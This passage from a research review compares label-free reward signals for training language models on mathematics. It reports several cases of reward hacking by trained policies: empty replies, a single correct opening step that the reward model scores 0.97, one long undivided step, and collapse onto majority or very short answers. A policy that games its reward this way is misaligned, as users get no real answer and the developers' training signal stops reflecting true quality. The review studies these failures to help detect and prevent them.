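| Human-labelled PRM, both | 47.2% | Collapsed | 46.5% |
| uPRM | 48.6% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| uPRM, both | 48.2% | 54.1% | 47.2% |

The difference is clearest on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where training with the human-labelled PRM collapsed within 50 updates, while the uPRM runs completed all 532 with no sign of hacking. The smaller mathematics policy also completed its runs with uPRM, but hacked the human-labelled PRM after several hundred updates.

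On Qwen2.5-7B, the policy hacked both PRMs, and its accuracies in the table come from checkpoints saved before that happened. With the human-labelled PRM, it began writing empty or nearly empty replies at around update 30. With uPRM, it began writing one correct step and stopping at about update 100. For example, when prompted for the least integer x for which 2|x| + 7 < 17, it wrote that it would start by isolating the absolute value, repeated the inequality and ended there, and uPRM scored this reply 0.97.

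Gadetsky and colleagues call this hacking milder because the text is relevant and correct, but the user still gets no answer. The step contains no error for the PRM to penalise, as with the "Thank you." replies in PURE's runs.

### Labels, known answers and the kind of hacking

The two PRMs differ in both their labels and their training method, since uPRM was trained with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised learning. To separate the effects of these differences, Gadetsky and colleagues had uPRM label the PRM800K solutions, then trained a new PRM on those labels with supervised learning. If supervised learning had caused the empty replies, they should have returned with the new PRM.

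Qwen2.5-7B hacked the new PRM by writing its whole solution as one long step rather than giving empty replies. In the published example, the reasoning is sound and the answer is right. The kind of hacking therefore seems to depend mainly on the labels. However, the test used only one policy and doesn't show which feature of the human labels makes empty replies score well.

Adding known answers for 10 percent of the problems did not reliably help, which conflicts with PURE's advice to use them as a safeguard. All three policies still hacked the human-labelled PRM, and in one run of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the hacking started earlier with the known answers than without them.

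This may be because the human-labelled PRM gave empty replies a reward of about 0.65. If real attempts succeed 70 percent of the time, known answers for a tenth of the problems offset a gap of only 0.07, by the same calculation as for PURE. The PRM would therefore have to give real attempts at least 0.58 for them to match empty replies. PURE's PRM may have met that condition for longer. Raising the share of problems with known answers, or the weight on them, would lower the threshold, but the team tested neither change.

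### A scorer from another model family

uPRM and all three policies are Qwen models, so they may share mistakes. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the signal from a different family and do without marks. A fixed Gemma model reads the policy's response, and each token earns

r_t = log P(token t | prompt, earlier tokens),

where P is Gemma's probability. A token with probability 0.5 earns −0.69 and one with probability 0.01 earns −4.61. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the method matches their tokens by character position. It then compares each reward with those at the same position in other responses to the same prompt.

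Using a model's probabilities as step rewards requires no judging prompt or scorer training, but it rewards predictable text whether or not it is correct. Gemma would probably give the invalid cancellation in 16/64 a low probability, but it might do the same for a correct but unusual shortcut.

The reward also favours repeating one answer over giving varied ones. Suppose Gemma assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two good answers. A policy that copies this mix gets an average reward of 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4 = −0.67, while a policy that always gives the first answer gets log 0.6 = −0.51. Gorbett and Shirazi warn that the policy could collapse towards the scorer's most probable outputs. They didn't see this happen, but they didn't test long training runs.

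The paper's experiments test policies of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended requests, so they don't show how well the method grades mathematical steps. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared answers to 805 prompts. Every trained policy won more than half of its comparisons with its starting version, with win rates from 52.5 to 71.4 percent. The standard error is up to 1.8 points, so the lowest win rate could be due to chance. The paper reports that the method matches DPO on one OLMo model, but the trained policy won only 44.0 percent of direct comparisons with the DPO version.

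The most useful experiment varies the scorer while training the same policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Scorer | Win rate against the untrained policy | Win rate against Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4B class | 70.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| Random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |

The untrained policy wins about 23 percent of comparisons with the Instruct model, so the random scorer gave no benefit by that measure. The Gemma scorer did best, but it is much larger than the policy. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scorer did no better than the smaller ones, which suggests that model family matters, though it doesn't rule out an effect of size.

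Gorbett and Shirazi also report beating RENT, a method that rewards the policy's own confidence, by 71.4 to 58.0 percent against the untrained policy. However, they write in their limitations section that they did not run RENT directly. Until they resolve this contradiction, the comparison between scorers is better evidence.

### Why confidence and majority votes work at first

RENT is one of several methods that compute rewards from the policy's own outputs alone. Confidence rewards are higher when the policy gives its tokens high probabilities or has little uncertainty about the next token. A majority-vote reward is 1 for each response that gives the most common final answer and 0 for the rest. Most of these methods score whole responses, but *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) describes a method that divides such a signal among an agent's turns.

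He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that these rewards sharpen the policy's existing preferences. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. With a fixed majority-vote reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy has odds

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

An actual update moves the policy only part of the way. If each update doubled the odds of an answer that started at 40 percent probability, its probability would rise to 57, 73 and then 84 percent, whether or not the answer was right. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and its probability keeps rising, the policy eventually gives only that answer.

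They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with a confidence reward. Its most probable response went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one, and its correctness did not change on the other 22.

Rewards based on majority votes can still be accurate when the majority answer is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a study in which only 37 percent of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92 percent of the rewards were. If ten responses are all wrong, and three agree while the other seven each give a different answer, the vote wrongly rewards the three but correctly gives the seven a 0.

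Training on many problems at once can also offset the effect of wrong majority votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the policy's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch account for the rest. In one batch, the combined update raised the expected true reward on 82 percent of the 76 problems whose majority answer was wrong.

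Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so a hundred errors of size 1 combine to a size of about 10, while a hundred in the same direction combine to 100. Wilson and colleagues found that flipping 30 percent of correct labels at random left the update's direction intact. In expectation, random flipping only shrinks the update, here to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 of its size. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length destroyed the direction. A learned reward model also gave measurably worse directions than majority voting.

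This may explain why a PRM can harm training more than its error rate suggests. A PRM biased toward opening sentences rewards the same behaviour on every problem, so averaging does not remove the bias. Even for majority votes, the result holds only for individual updates. Over a full run, training on known answers still produced the better policy.

### How confidence and majority votes fail

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, majority voting initially matched known answers. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning delayed the decline, but even their most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 updates. The form of the failure depended on the reward:

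- Majority voting declined slowly, as did a confidence reward called self-certainty.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers the product.
- Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

*JURY-RL* (2026) points out that GRPO adds to the pressure against minority answers. When 15 of 16 responses agree, each of the 15 gets an advantage of 0.26 and the one that disagrees gets −3.87. If that response is the only correct one, the update strongly discourages it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that majority voting drives a policy towards one answer for every question. The paper's remedy is to exclude the final answer's tokens from the update, so that training changes only the reasoning before the answer.

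Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. He et al. saw no collapse in 600 updates with 128 problems or fewer, but consistently saw hacking with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong even improved accuracy on other tests. They suggest that training on a small set changes the policy only locally. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to interactions between problems and reports that removing the direction the problems shared prevented collapse.

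A few outside checks can help, depending on where developers use them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, known answers for 20 percent of problems prevented majority-vote collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. PURE chose its 10 percent at random. Another study in the survey used a Lean proof check to decide whether to accept the majority answer. With this check, one model averaged 35.40 percent accuracy across nine tests, compared with 35.56 percent with known answers.

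Having the policy judge its solutions can also work better than rewarding its confidence. He and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The accuracy of the policy's verdicts fell at around update 200 and then recovered, while its solutions kept improving. uPRM is closer to this self-judging than to rewarding confidence. But checking a Countdown solution takes only arithmetic, whereas checking an olympiad proof can be nearly as hard as writing one.

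### Gains from random rewards

Improvement after training doesn't prove that the reward carried useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4 percent before training.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Known answers | 29.1 points |
| Majority answer | 27.1 points |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
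| Random, with a 50 percent chance of 1 | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards. The Qwen gains were also much smaller on the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the models' training data. There, rewards not based on known answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

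Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65 percent of its MATH-500 solutions, though it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 95 percent. Making each response start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

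Random rewards favour no response on average, so something else must have strengthened the habit. Shao, Li and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change. With a typical limit of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before the policy samples new responses, while one with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. Clipping may therefore favour what the policy already tends to write. When the team removed clipping, results rose or fell by chance.

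In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute that clipping is enough. They find that clipping makes the policy more certain under random rewards, but that greater certainty alone doesn't improve accuracy.

Memorisation may also explain the gains. According to a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test without memorised problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised shortcuts.

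But memorisation can't explain all the gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two checkpoints of one OLMo model on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The effect therefore depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Results also varied widely between runs, so a single successful run is weak evidence. In another set of 16 runs, the later checkpoint went from 13.5 to 80 percent in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average.

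A low starting score can also exaggerate a gain. If the prompt or answer format lowers a model's score before training, training can raise the score by fixing the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers on such rewards, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

### Which comparisons still hold

These findings cast more doubt on uPRM's reinforcement learning results than on its ProcessBench results. All three policies trained with uPRM are Qwen2.5 models, two of them from the mathematics series, and Gadetsky and colleagues report no run with random rewards. The policies came close to the accuracy of training on known answers, but this is therefore only weak evidence that uPRM's scores were informative.

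The absence of hacking doesn't settle the matter either. No policy can hack a random reward, because no response gets a higher reward on average than any other, and a noisy PRM could be hard to exploit for the same reason. But uPRM's scores can be exploited, since Qwen2.5-7B learned to get high scores with a single opening step.

uPRM also did better than a random reward would be expected to. On MATH-500, the random reward left Qwen2.5-Math-7B 7.7 points behind training on known answers, while uPRM put it 2.8 points ahead. The two experiments used different problems and settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that uPRM's whole effect was spurious. The same missing control affects PURE and conditional reward modelling, whose gains also come partly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It doesn't affect the evidence that their policies collapsed.

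More tests on Qwen wouldn't settle the question. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen with Llama in three settings, which were training with few problems, with wrong labels and with rewards from the policy's own outputs. Qwen generally improved on mathematics and science, while Llama quickly reached a high training reward but improved less on new problems. A Llama model improved in all three settings after extra training on mathematical text followed by fine-tuning on written reasoning. A model's earlier training therefore matters more than its family.

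Gorbett and Shirazi's experiments are better controlled in this respect because they use policies from four model families and include a scorer with random weights. An equivalent test of uPRM would be to train some Llama or OLMo policies with its step scores and others with the same scores randomly shuffled between responses, then evaluate them all on problems written after the models were trained.
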